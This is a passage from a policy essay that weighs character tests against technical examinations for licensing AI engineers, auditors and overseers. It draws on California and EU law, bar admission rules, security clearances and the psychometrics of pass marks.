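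The designation is voluntary, but it could still matter in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the statute is relevant to the case but not conclusive. BSA fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as a defence. An earlier version of SB 813 went further and would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

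AB 1405 is closer to a licence because, from 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Such an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may be a person, a partnership or a corporation.

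Registration is compulsory, but the statute sets no entry examination or minimum qualification. Auditors must supply their business name and contact details, the state laws under which they conduct audits, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They must also explain which standards they apply and list any relevant certificates. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not a recommendation by the state.

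Most of the law's requirements concern conduct after registration. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skills to do it competently, and they must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Auditors must exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", but the statute does not specify how to assess the quality of that judgement. Their reports must disclose the audit's limits, including gaps in their evidence.

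AB 1405 relies largely on rules about relationships to protect auditors' integrity. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a responsible role in the same matter at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek or accept a job with that company while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text does not. An auditor who hopes for a job there can therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

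Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, refer a violation to the Attorney General and remove the auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. California will thus come close to pure output regulation, driven mainly by complaints. A company that has paid for a favourable audit has little reason to complain about it, so enforcement will depend heavily on reports from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a violation.

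Licensed accountants and their firms can meet the law's reporting and independence requirements by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. They will probably be the largest group on the register to have passed a licensing examination, but that examination tests accountancy. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence and conduct, so it may ask more of other auditors in future.

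### Overseers and people who already hold licences

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. The Act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and border control as high-risk. Under amendments made in 2026, the duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

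Competence here includes some judgement as well as technique. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and decide when to disregard the output or stop the system. Authority, which the employer grants, matters as much as any personal quality. A skilled and honest nurse who notices that an AI system has ranked a patient too low cannot help if the hospital forbids her to change the ranking.

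Article 26(2) does not mention character and creates no examination or register. The deployer decides who is competent, so a hospital could satisfy the requirement with serious supervised practice or a short online course, at least until a regulator or a court asked whether the training was enough. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (for most firms, whichever is higher), but the overseer has no licence that could be revoked.

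The Act's AI literacy duty is broader and weaker. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that staff working with AI had enough skill and understanding to use it in an informed way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage firms to train their staff. Whether Article 4 still places a duty on firms depends on the wording of the 2026 amendments. Neither the original nor the Commission's version would stop an untrained person from working with AI.

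New Jersey's A4731 concerns the use of AI by people who already hold professional licences. A rule like this does not require creating a new profession, because doctors and engineers have already met a board's requirements, and the same board can discipline them for using AI badly. It would not cover most of the people who build AI tools, because they have no professional licence. A doctor's licence is also limited evidence that she can recognise an AI system's mistakes.

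None of the laws and proposals in the table below expressly requires a check of a person's past honesty or a test of their judgement before they start work.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it rests on | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's licence for AI engineers | People who build commercial AI products | Technique at entry; character through professional culture; judgement in malpractice and disciplinary cases | No, a proposal |
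| Turner and Goodman's UK scheme | Anyone who develops AI systems for pay | Technique at entry, then a code meant to instil integrity | No, a proposal |
| Ní Fhaoláin and Hines's AI architect | The person who certifies a system | Personal accountability, with the entry test left open | No, a proposal |
| AI driver's licence | Users of advanced AI systems | Technique, from a short course and examination | No, a proposal |
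| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek IVO status | Technical expertise and independence; doubts about integrity can count towards removal | Voluntary; the state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | People and firms that conduct covered AI audits | Disclosure at entry, then duties of independence, skill and professional judgement | Yes, from 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Human overseers of high-risk systems, through their employers | Technique and some judgement, plus authority to act | Yes, on deployers, from December 2027 at the earliest |
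| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI, through their employers | Technique | On firms in the 2024 text; the Commission proposed encouragement instead |

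## The case for character

The argument for checking an AI engineer's character before she starts work has four steps. Outsiders cannot inspect much of the work at frontier developers. Employers reward speed. Safety therefore depends on whether the people inside report problems and refuse bad orders. So a licence should select people of integrity and bind them to act on it. Most of these steps come from writers who want AI engineers to take an oath like the one doctors take.

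### The argument, step by step

On the first step, Sharma writes that "neither consumers nor regulators can truly look inside the black boxes". In an interview with Fordham University, she said that engineers do have the information, as they know both how to build these systems and what is going on in their companies. She accepts that even developers cannot explain exactly how a model reaches its decisions. But an engineer can report which tests the firm ran, which it skipped and what the results were, and her integrity would matter in making those reports.

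Sharma supports the second step with recent history. Several large companies had chatbots in development but held them back for fear of false or bigoted answers, then rushed them out after ChatGPT appeared. Google had earlier built a tool that could identify strangers from a photograph and kept it private because it seemed too dangerous, but Clearview AI and PimEyes released similar tools anyway. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that staff, including senior executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The executives' support suggests that their firms could not easily slow down alone.

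The third step relies on engineers who will say no. Sharma compares them with physicians, whom a hospital cannot order to see twice as many patients if that means treating them badly. Siafakas (2021), in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, hopes that an oath would protect scientists from misuse by "malicious employers, corporations, or governments". But safety also depends on a firm's procedures, outside auditors and the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Reporting takes less courage under such rules, but somebody still has to decide to do it.

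One person's refusal may also achieve nothing if the manager can give the task to someone else. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post, suggests surveying laboratory staff about a pledge to stop work together if agreed conditions are met. A compulsory licence might have a similar effect, because any replacement would have the same duty to refuse. But it would have to cover everyone who could do the work, including people like Clearview's founder, who had little expertise in AI and relied on free code and published research.

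The conclusion has two parts, selecting people and binding them, and the oath writers deal almost entirely with binding.

### What the oaths would do

In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She thought of it at her son's white coat ceremony, where new medical students recite their promises. One of the oath's promises is "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." A disciplinary board could try to apply that to a particular system, but it could do much less with the promise to remember that every dataset contains someone's story. The article proposes no penalty for breaking either promise.

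Siafakas, a physician at the University of Crete, proposes that students swear an oath when they graduate or receive a licence to practise. They would promise to prevent corrupt practices even at the risk of their lives, and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons. Those who broke the oath could lose the right to work in AI. The weapons promise would shut out people who work lawfully on national defence, however honest they are.

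OCTAI, a group based in Oxford University's theology faculty, held an invitation-only workshop to write an oath for AI practitioners. The public draft, OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, has a religious and a secular version. Signatories of the open letter promise to speak up when their conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession. They also acknowledge "wide variation in individual agency to effect change or speak out". This is realistic, because a new graduate on a temporary visa risks far more by objecting than a head of research does.

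There is little evidence that oaths change behaviour. Siafakas believes that people who take one will most likely feel bound by it, but he concedes that the Hippocratic Oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He therefore wants regulators and a treaty as well. An oath also cannot screen out dishonest people, because they can recite it too.

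Sharma proposes a stronger way to bind engineers, which is to let them be sued for malpractice. She argues that engineers could then refuse an order by pointing to their liability, and that employers who paid for their insurance would have a reason not to give the order. This would probably work on people of ordinary character because it makes refusal easier, and the better it works, the less a licence needs to select for unusual integrity.

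### How American lawyers prove their character

The American bar has screened applicants for character longer than almost any other profession. Harvard Law School's *A Higher Bar* quotes the Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode, who wrote that educational standards came and went while "virtue remained a constant prerequisite, in form if not in fact".

*Board of Bar Examiners Rule V* (Massachusetts Board of Bar Examiners, 2018) requires the board to report on each candidate's character after the written examination. Thirteen kinds of information prompt further inquiry, including crimes, cheating at university, misconduct at work, neglected debts, and mental or emotional instability. A candidate with a doubtful record first attends an informal interview with one or more board members. If that does not settle the matter, the board offers a formal hearing with sworn testimony and cross-examination.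 A candidate who loses can ask the chief justice of the state's highest court to order another hearing.

An applicant to the bar must prove good character. Massachusetts requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. In California, as *Bernstein v. Committee of Bar Examiners* explains, the applicant must first present enough evidence to make a prima facie case, which the examiners may then try to rebut. The applicant in the State Bar Court of California's *Applicant D Opinion* failed at the first stage, so the court did not rule on his complaint that the standards were vague. Older decisions quoted in *Hallinan v. Committee of Bar Examiners* also allow California to refuse an applicant on evidence that would not be enough to disbar a practising lawyer.

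Bar applicants supply much of the evidence of their character themselves. The rules of the State Bar of California (2026) require them to verify what they file or declare it under penalty of perjury, and the bar uses their fingerprints to check for criminal records. The Pennsylvania Board of Law Examiners' *Importance of Candor* tells applicants who are unsure whether a question covers something to assume that it does. Massachusetts presumes that an applicant who leaves out a material fact lacks good character, unless she can show otherwise. The form is a small test of honesty, because the board can compare the answers with other records. It is one of the few points at which examiners see an applicant's behaviour for themselves instead of reading other people's accounts.

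Referees are less informative, because applicants usually choose them. Tarra Simmons, who had been to prison before she studied law, brought three, including a sitting judge, to her hearing in Washington state in 2017. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, the bar's lawyer presented no evidence and made no recommendation, but the board recommended refusing her admission to the bar. The state's Supreme Court unanimously admitted her.

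Past misconduct does not always disqualify an applicant. Massachusetts considers the candidate's age at the time, how long ago it happened, how serious it was, and what she has done since. These factors leave much room for disagreement. Lexplug's *In re Glass* summarises the case of Stephen Glass, a magazine journalist who invented material for his articles in the 1990s and later applied to the California bar. A hearing judge and two of the three judges on a review panel favoured admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused in 2014 because the fraud was serious and he had made misleading statements and omissions when applying to the bar. A board for AI engineers would have no more exact method of judging whether an applicant had reformed.

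### Security clearances and the vetting of AI staff

A security clearance, which gives access to American state secrets, involves a more intrusive check. The US adjudicative guidelines that took effect in June 2017 cover thirteen areas:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
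- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

For each area, the guidelines list facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. For example, large gambling debts count against an applicant, but debts from a medical emergency count for less if the applicant has dealt with them responsibly. An official must then weigh the good and bad information together to assess the "whole person", including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive, any lasting change in behaviour, and whether someone could use the facts for blackmail. If the official still has doubts after weighing all this, they count against the applicant.

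Some of these questions concern a person's circumstances more than their virtue, unlike most of the bar's questions. An honest official with a sick child and a large debt may be easier to bribe than a less honest one with savings.

The closest recent equivalent for AI is a European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). Signing is voluntary, and developers run the checks themselves. No American or EU rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a public authority to test whether such staff would report a danger or refuse an order.

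The code's checks are meant to prevent theft and sabotage, so they screen for people who will not misuse access. The oath writers want people who will sometimes disobey, and vetting for one quality may not find the other. For example, an engineer who would never copy a model's parameters onto a memory stick might also never tell anyone that the firm had skipped a test.

### Vague standards and who they exclude

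The case of Raphael Konigsberg shows how a board can misuse a character test. He passed California's bar examination in the early 1950s but refused to tell the examiners whether he had ever been a Communist. They decided that he had not proved his good character, although 42 people had vouched for him. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1957) the US Supreme Court overturned the decision. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "good moral character" could be defined in an almost unlimited number of ways, each reflecting the definer's prejudices. The examiners asked again, Konigsberg again refused to answer, and in 1961 the Court upheld his exclusion by five votes to four because his silence had obstructed their inquiry.

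Rhode's article "Moral Character as a Professional Credential" (1985) combined this history with a survey of bar authorities. The authorities refused only about 0.2 per cent of applicants on character grounds, and their decisions were erratic. One local committee in Michigan declined to certify an applicant who had broken a fishing-licence law ten years earlier. Around the same time, examiners elsewhere in the state admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building. Rhode also linked the stricter checks of the 1920s and 1930s to established lawyers' wish to keep out Jews and recent immigrants from eastern Europe.

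Sexuality was also treated as a question of character. In a 1978 case reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Good Moral Character*, Florida's bar examiners asked the state's Supreme Court whether a gay applicant who was otherwise fully qualified could be admitted. The court said he could.

Defenders of character tests can reply that these failures came from poor definitions of character, which later rules have partly corrected. On the day of the first Konigsberg ruling, the Supreme Court held in another case that any qualification for the bar must be rationally connected to fitness to practise. The State Bar of California's *Factors That May Be Taken into Consideration* breaks good character down into honesty, fairness, candour, trustworthiness and several kinds of respect for law and other people. An AI board could go further and consider only specific acts, such as falsifying a test result,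 lying to a regulator or punishing a colleague who reported a danger.

A narrow list of disqualifying acts would be fairer but would reveal less about an applicant's character. An opinion in *Kwasnik v. State Bar* objected that good moral character "embraces much more than the absence of demonstrated wrongful acts". The same is true of integrity. No public body has been investigating AI engineers, so few would have a record of the listed acts, and almost everyone would pass at first.

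Excluding people by origin would be especially harmful in AI. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that among top researchers at American institutions, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. A licence modelled on the clearance system could therefore exclude a large part of the field without considering applicants' conduct.

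### Do people have stable characters?

Some psychologists and philosophers, known as situationists, think that behaviour depends more on circumstances than on lasting traits. They would doubt the value of assessing integrity even if a board could define it well and apply the definition fairly.

Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The experimenters told some that they were late, some that they should go straight over and some that they had time to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Sixteen of the 40 students offered help. The rate was 63 per cent among those told they had time to spare, 45 per cent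 among those told to go straight over and 10 per cent among those told they were late. The students' answers to questions about their religious outlook did not predict who would help.

The philosopher John Doris built on such findings in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that few people have broad traits, such as honesty in every kind of situation. People may have narrower traits, so that someone might be reliably truthful in a laboratory notebook and still lie about his taxes.

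The seminary experiment alone cannot support such a broad conclusion. Its groups were small, with only about ten students in the greatest hurry. It measured helpfulness rather than honesty, and a student who hurried past was also keeping a promise to the experimenter waiting for him.

Defenders of traits have a more general answer, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed from 1979. A single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single question is a poor measure of knowledge, but traits show in behaviour averaged over many occasions. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. The average correlation between a child's behaviour on one test and on another was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A standard formula gives the expected correlation between two averages, each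 taken over *k* such tests, when single tests correlate at *r*:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With nine tests and *r* = 0.23, this is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. So a child's average honesty over nine tests is a fairly good guide to her average over another nine.

Doris replies that an average is a much weaker guide to behaviour on any particular occasion. On the same assumptions, the correlation between the nine-test average and one new test is √(0.73 × 0.23), or about 0.41. That is higher than the 0.23 between two single tests, but many children with good records would still cheat.

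Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the licence's purpose. Modest differences in average honesty are worth finding if the worry is the total number of false reports from thousands of engineers over a decade, but they are a weak safeguard against a single bad decision just before a launch. A board would also rarely have nine comparable observations of an applicant. It would have a form, some references and perhaps one bad episode, and studies of lawyers have found only weak links between such information and later discipline. Doris's account of narrow traits suggests that an AI board should look at how applicants have behaved in technical work and give less weight to debts or cheating at school. Supervised practice could supply many observations of that behaviour.

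### How a test could choose the wrong people

Examiners can mistake conformity for integrity. California had suspended Willis Hall's employment agency licence for 20 days over his conduct in running the agency. When he applied to the bar, the examiners rejected him, largely because he had not shown enough remorse (Tobriner, 1979, *Hall v. Committee of Bar Examiners*). The state's Supreme Court disagreed with them. An applicant who believes he did nothing wrong can express remorse only by lying, so the examiners were in effect penalising Hall for being honest. An AI licensing board might similarly prefer an engineer who apologised for delaying a launch to one who still thought the delay was right.

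Applicants also learn what to hide, because those who admit to a mistake have to explain it and those whose misconduct nobody discovered do not. Questions meant to protect clients also gave some future lawyers a reason to avoid treatment that would create a record. In a 2014 survey of students at 15 American law schools by Jerome Organ and colleagues, 45 per cent said that a possible threat to their admission to the bar would discourage them from seeking help for a mental-health problem, and 63 per cent said the same about an alcohol or drug problem.

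The most serious risk for AI is that a board would turn away the people most likely to raise an alarm. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. The board that heard his case found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against him, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. He had advised against a crash programme to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result, citing defects in his character. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

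A licensing board would face similar cases in AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Supporters of the oaths see this as the sort of candour a licence should reward. But a board that relied on employers' references might be told that such people were disloyal or hard to manage. The board could reduce this risk by not counting lawful warnings against an applicant and by consulting former colleagues as well as managers.

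### The approval case

Suppose the engineer who must decide on the seventh isolation check had already passed a review like the one for lawyers. The board would know that she had no serious criminal record, had paid her debts and had filled in her form truthfully. The review would rule out some people who should not have her job, but the board would still know little about whether she would write "unfinished" in the log while her manager stood at her desk.

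Evidence from her work would be more useful. If colleagues at her last firm said she had twice held up a release and been right once, both decisions would count in her favour. But the board might never hear about them, because firms keep such episodes confidential and former managers have little to gain by disclosing them.

Even with a good record, she would have only an hour to decide, the day before a public launch. The study of seminary students suggests that time pressure may affect what she does more than her character does. The firm could remove much of that pressure by forbidding managers to set deadlines for safety approvals, which would help honest and less honest engineers alike.

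Her manager set the deadline. If only engineers need a licence, he can assign the next approval to whichever licensed engineer objects least. A character test should therefore probably cover him too, as fit and proper tests in banking cover senior managers. Sharma's rule that whoever gives final approval answers for all the work behind it would give the engineer a strong reason to refuse, but the manager could still keep asking for approval.

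And however honest she is, she still needs technique and judgement to decide whether the run is safe enough to start.

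## The case for technique

Many developers who rushed out diagnostic tools during the COVID-19 pandemic wanted to help, but their tools failed. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021), in a review of 62 such models that Sharma cites, found that some teams had compared chest X-rays of infected adults with X-rays of uninfected children aged one to five. A model can do well on those images by telling adults from children. An honest developer who missed the problem would have reported the results in good faith. A lecturer could explain the mistake in ten minutes, and an examiner could test with one question whether a candidate would spot it.

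The case for technique starts from the fact that good will does not prevent plain errors. Its supporters can also argue that a technical test is fairer to applicants than an inquiry into their character.

### Fairness to applicants

Raphael Konigsberg passed California's bar examination, and only the character check kept him out. A multiple-choice exam cannot exclude candidates in that way, because the score depends only on how many questions they answer correctly, not on their politics or friends. ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, runs such an exam for AI auditors.

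Applicants can also find out in advance what they need to know. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, publishes a "body of knowledge" for each of its examinations and promises in its *Certification FAQs* that nothing outside it will appear in the test. Candidates who fail see their percentage in each subject area and can study the weak ones before retaking the test. California's bar examiners rejected Willis Hall for showing too little remorse, and he had nothing comparable to study.

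Appeals are possible but limited. A candidate who fails ISACA's examination can pay $75 to have it rescored, and IAPP has an appeals form. But neither organisation tells candidates which questions they got wrong, because future candidates could then learn the answers. ISACA also does not reissue scores when it updates a question, so someone who failed because of a badly written question might never know. This matters more for a licence than for a voluntary certificate, because a licensing result decides whether a person may work. A public board could keep its questions secret and still let an independent expert inspect the disputed ones.

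### How examiners build a licensing test

Test developers usually begin by surveying practitioners about which tasks they perform, how often they perform them and how much damage a mistake would do. But a survey can only cover work that people already do. If few firms properly check whether a model under test can reach the internet, few practitioners will list that check as part of their job.

A panel of experts can add what the survey missed, but in a new field many of the experts work for the companies concerned. China's human resources and industry ministries issued the *National Occupational Standard for AI Engineering Personnel* (2021), which Baidu, SenseTime and several other AI companies helped draft. These companies know the work well, but they have an interest in keeping the requirements close to what their staff already do.

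The exam developers then write a content outline, which sets each subject's share of the test. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists governance and risk at 33 per cent, AI operations at 46 per cent, and auditing tools and techniques at 21 per cent, or about 30, 41 and 19 of the 90 questions.

Specialists write questions to fit the outline. Each ISACA question has four options and one best answer. Exam developers usually try out new questions on real candidates without counting the results. In the examination described in IAPP's candidate handbook (2024), 15 of the 100 questions did not count. A new question is probably faulty if strong candidates get it wrong more often than weak ones.

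Candidates often sit different versions of the same examination. According to the *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, versions of an IAPP examination follow one outline and share some questions. Shared questions help statisticians work out whether a group scored badly because its version was harder or because its members knew less.

All this checking requires many candidates. A test for people who approve frontier models might have only a few hundred, and the American licensing examination for software engineers ended in 2019 after attracting very few candidates.

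### Setting the pass mark

Many licensing bodies set the pass mark by a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of practitioners first agrees what a candidate who only just deserves the licence can do. Each panel member then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. It can help to imagine a hundred of these candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

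Suppose that a test has five questions and the averages are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The pass mark is

0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.5 out of 5

or 70 per cent. Nobody can score 3.5 when each question is simply right or wrong, so on this short test a candidate would need four correct answers to reach it. A hundred questions with the same average would give a pass mark of 70.

The result depends heavily on the judges. If every judge's estimates were 0.05 higher on every question, the pass mark on the longer test would rise from 70 to 75. Judges also find the task difficult. James Impara and Barbara Plake (1998) asked school teachers to estimate how their own pupils would do on a test, and the estimates were not very accurate, especially for borderline pupils. The Angoff method therefore puts human opinion back into the examination, but the judges do not know whose results they are deciding.

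IAPP sets its pass marks in a similar way, though it does not name the method. After a trial period and a statistical analysis, a board of experts looks at each question and decides how many correct answers a candidate needs to pass. IAPP then reports that number as 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, so a score of 300 does not mean that the candidate answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

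### Mistakes near the pass mark

Any test score contains some luck, such as whether the questions happened to cover what a candidate had revised. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, on a scale from 0 for pure luck to 1 for no luck at all. A candidate's true score is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test. The typical gap between her true score and her score on one day is the standard error of measurement:

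standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If reliability is 0.9, which is good for a professional examination, and candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. A candidate whose true score is 2 points below the pass mark will pass if measurement error adds at least 2 points, which is 0.63 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about 26 per cent of the time. A candidate whose true score is 2 points above the mark fails equally often.

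Retakes help the weaker candidate, and ISACA allows four attempts in twelve months. If she learned nothing between attempts and the results were independent, her chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70 per cent.

A board could raise the pass mark by 3 points. A candidate whose true score is 2 points below the old mark would then have about a 6 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, down from 26 per cent. But a candidate whose true score is 2 points above the old mark would fail about 62 per cent of the time. It makes sense to accept more wrongful failures if the licence lets people approve dangerous systems, and fewer if it covers routine work. Doubling the length of the test would reduce both wrongful passes and wrongful failures, from 26 per cent to about 19 per cent for these candidates at the original mark.

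These calculations cannot show whether the test measures the right thing. Maryland could have tested its barbers on the histology of hair very reliably without measuring how well they cut it.

### What existing AI credentials test

The medical educator George Miller (1990) distinguished four levels at which an examiner can assess a doctor: whether she knows the facts, knows how to use them, can use them in a test, and uses them in her daily work. These levels make it easier to compare the three main AI credentials below, none of which is a licence.

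| Credential | Who may apply | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Professional (AIGP), from IAPP | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours 45 minutes | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 |
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA | At its launch, people with a current credential in accounting, internal audit or IT audit | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours 30 minutes | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 |
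| China's AI engineering certificate, junior grade | People with 64 hours of training and, for example, a relevant degree | A theory paper of at least 90 minutes and a practical test of at least 2 hours | 60 out of 100 in each part |

The AIGP tests knowledge and, to some extent, the ability to apply it. About 30 per cent of the questions in the 2024 version referred to case studies of AI development and use, which require more than recall. But candidates only choose among prewritten answers and never have to draft a policy or find a fault in a system.

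The tasks on ISACA's list for AI auditors are almost entirely practical, such as evaluating whether a firm's controls are effective and its incident plans adequate. The AAIA examination covers this work with multiple-choice questions, so it too stops at Miller's second level. The entry rule adds some evidence of practical ability, because auditors need experience to get the older credentials, but that experience may not have involved AI. ISACA has changed the rule since the launch.

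In the practical part of the Chinese certificate, candidates carry out design tasks and simulated operations in front of at least three assessors. Even junior engineers are expected to install the software for building neural networks, train a model and put it to use. The standard lists honesty and incorruptibility among its rules of conduct, but examiners mark only theoretical knowledge and professional ability.

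Engineers choose one of five specialisms, such as computer vision or AI chips. Every engineer must know something about AI safety and ethics, but none of the five is safety testing. Beijing's human resources bureau has separate rules on professional titles for AI staff, and these include a specialism in safety governance, which covers testing systems for risks.

### Practical tests and their costs

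Multiple-choice examinations favour knowledge that is easy to mark. IAPP and ISACA also count correct answers across the whole paper, with no minimum for any subject, so a candidate who knows a lot about privacy law can make up for knowing little about how to test an AI system. The engineer in the approval case could hold either certificate without understanding how a package server can let a model out of a sealed network.

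Defenders of technique can reply that this is a reason to write better tests. A board could build a copy of the sealed network, plant two ways out, and give the engineer three hours to find them. It would also count how many harmless settings she reported as dangerous, because someone who flags everything would find both without understanding either. The board could require her to pass this part however well she did on the rest, as the Chinese scheme does with its practical test.

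Requiring two passes would also exclude more competent people. A candidate whose true score is 2 points above the pass mark in both parts would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing each, given the reliability assumed earlier, but only about a 54 per cent chance of passing both at once. Shanghai reduces this problem in its examination for AI trainers, who prepare data for AI models and adjust the models for particular uses. Someone who fails one part can retake only that part within two years (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, 2026).

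Practical tests cost more because they need equipment and assessors, but Shanghai has run them on a large scale. People sat its AI trainer assessment about 16,300 times in 2025 and about 10,900 passed, according to *AI Trainers Are in Hot Demand*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Every candidate must take a theory test and a practical one. A test for frontier developers would be much harder to build because few assessors understand the work, and most who do are probably colleagues or competitors of the candidates. Assessors who can see the candidate could also bring back some of the favouritism that written papers removed. A fixed score sheet and several independent assessors would limit this.

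### Coaching

ISACA sells a database of more than 200 practice questions for its own AI audit examination. Candidates will learn some things from it that are useful at work and others that only help them guess what an examiner wants. IAPP keeps its training staff away from its examination questions, as its accreditation requires, but commercial tutors can still teach candidates to recognise typical wrong answers.

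Coaching does the least harm when the test resembles the work. A pilot who practises engine failures in a simulator for an exam also gets better at handling them. An engineer who prepared for the network test by finding escape routes in dozens of practice networks would learn much of what the board wants her to know. The board would have to keep changing the routes, or candidates would memorise them.

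### What a pass proves

ISACA's candidate guide describes the pass mark as the "minimum standard of knowledge", but ISACA also tells candidates there that certification "proves to employers that you have what it takes to add value". Employers and the public could easily take a pass as proof that someone is fit for a job the test did not cover. From 2029, auditors on California's register will have to list their relevant certificates, and many clients will not know how little some of those certificates involve.

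The risk would grow if a law gave an existing certificate new powers. Singapore began certifying AI engineers in 2019 with such a law in mind. AI Singapore's *AI Certification* explains that if AI regulation becomes law, qualified engineers or auditors will have to review and certify some of the AI systems that organisations deploy, and that the national AI programme hoped its certificate would qualify people to do this. A professional association has since taken over the certificate and awards it for competence and work experience. Defenders of technique could limit the risk by having each licence list the tasks its holder has shown she can do, much like the graded licences Arrow discussed.

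People may also stop learning once they have passed. IAPP's certificate lasts two years, and holders renew it by paying a fee and collecting 20 education credits. They can earn up to 12 at a single conference, so two conferences could be enough, and nobody tests what they learned there. ISACA does not let certificate holders retake the examination while they are certified. By contrast, airline pilots in Europe must pass a check of their flying skills every six months, usually in a simulator.

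AI changes faster than airliners, so the argument for retesting is at least as strong. China's standard dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and someone who passed a test based on it might know little about the systems firms now build. Regular practical tests would deal with outdated knowledge if the board kept updating their content.

Retesting would do less to prevent minimum compliance, in which people do only what the test requires. If the examination covers seven isolation checks, engineers and their managers may treat those seven as the whole of safety and ignore an unlisted eighth way out. The best reply is that even a low minimum would improve a good deal of current work. Sharma cites a second, larger review in which nearly all the pandemic prediction models were inadequate, and many had faults that an exam could have covered.

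### Tests for deployers

People who use AI systems at work need different tests from those who build them. A nurse who oversees a system for sorting emergency patients needs to recognise when it has ranked someone wrongly, but she does not have to know how to train a model. EU law will leave the hospital to decide who is competent to do this. A technical test would give the hospital and any regulator better evidence of that competence than a certificate of attendance.

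Most general courses in using AI would not be enough. Shanghai's human resources bureau has published a sample outline for a test in using AI models. Writing prompts earns 40 per cent of the marks and using model tools earns 20 per cent, and the test also covers building AI agents. These skills help an employee get useful work out of a model, but an overseer also has to notice when a plausible answer is wrong.

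A hospital could test this directly by showing the nurse 200 past cases with the system's rankings, 20 of which are wrong, and asking her which ones she would change. The score should count both the errors she catches and the correct rankings she changes, since a nurse who changed every ranking would catch all 20 errors but also spoil the 180 correct ones.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise result. With a pass mark of 18, a nurse who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run would pass about 21 per cent of the time. The hospital could include more errors or spread the test over several sessions.

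She would also need to take the test on the system she uses. Pilots of large aircraft must qualify separately for each type, because skill with one does not guarantee skill with another. AI systems can change more in one update than an aircraft does in years, so the hospital should test her again after any update that might change the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

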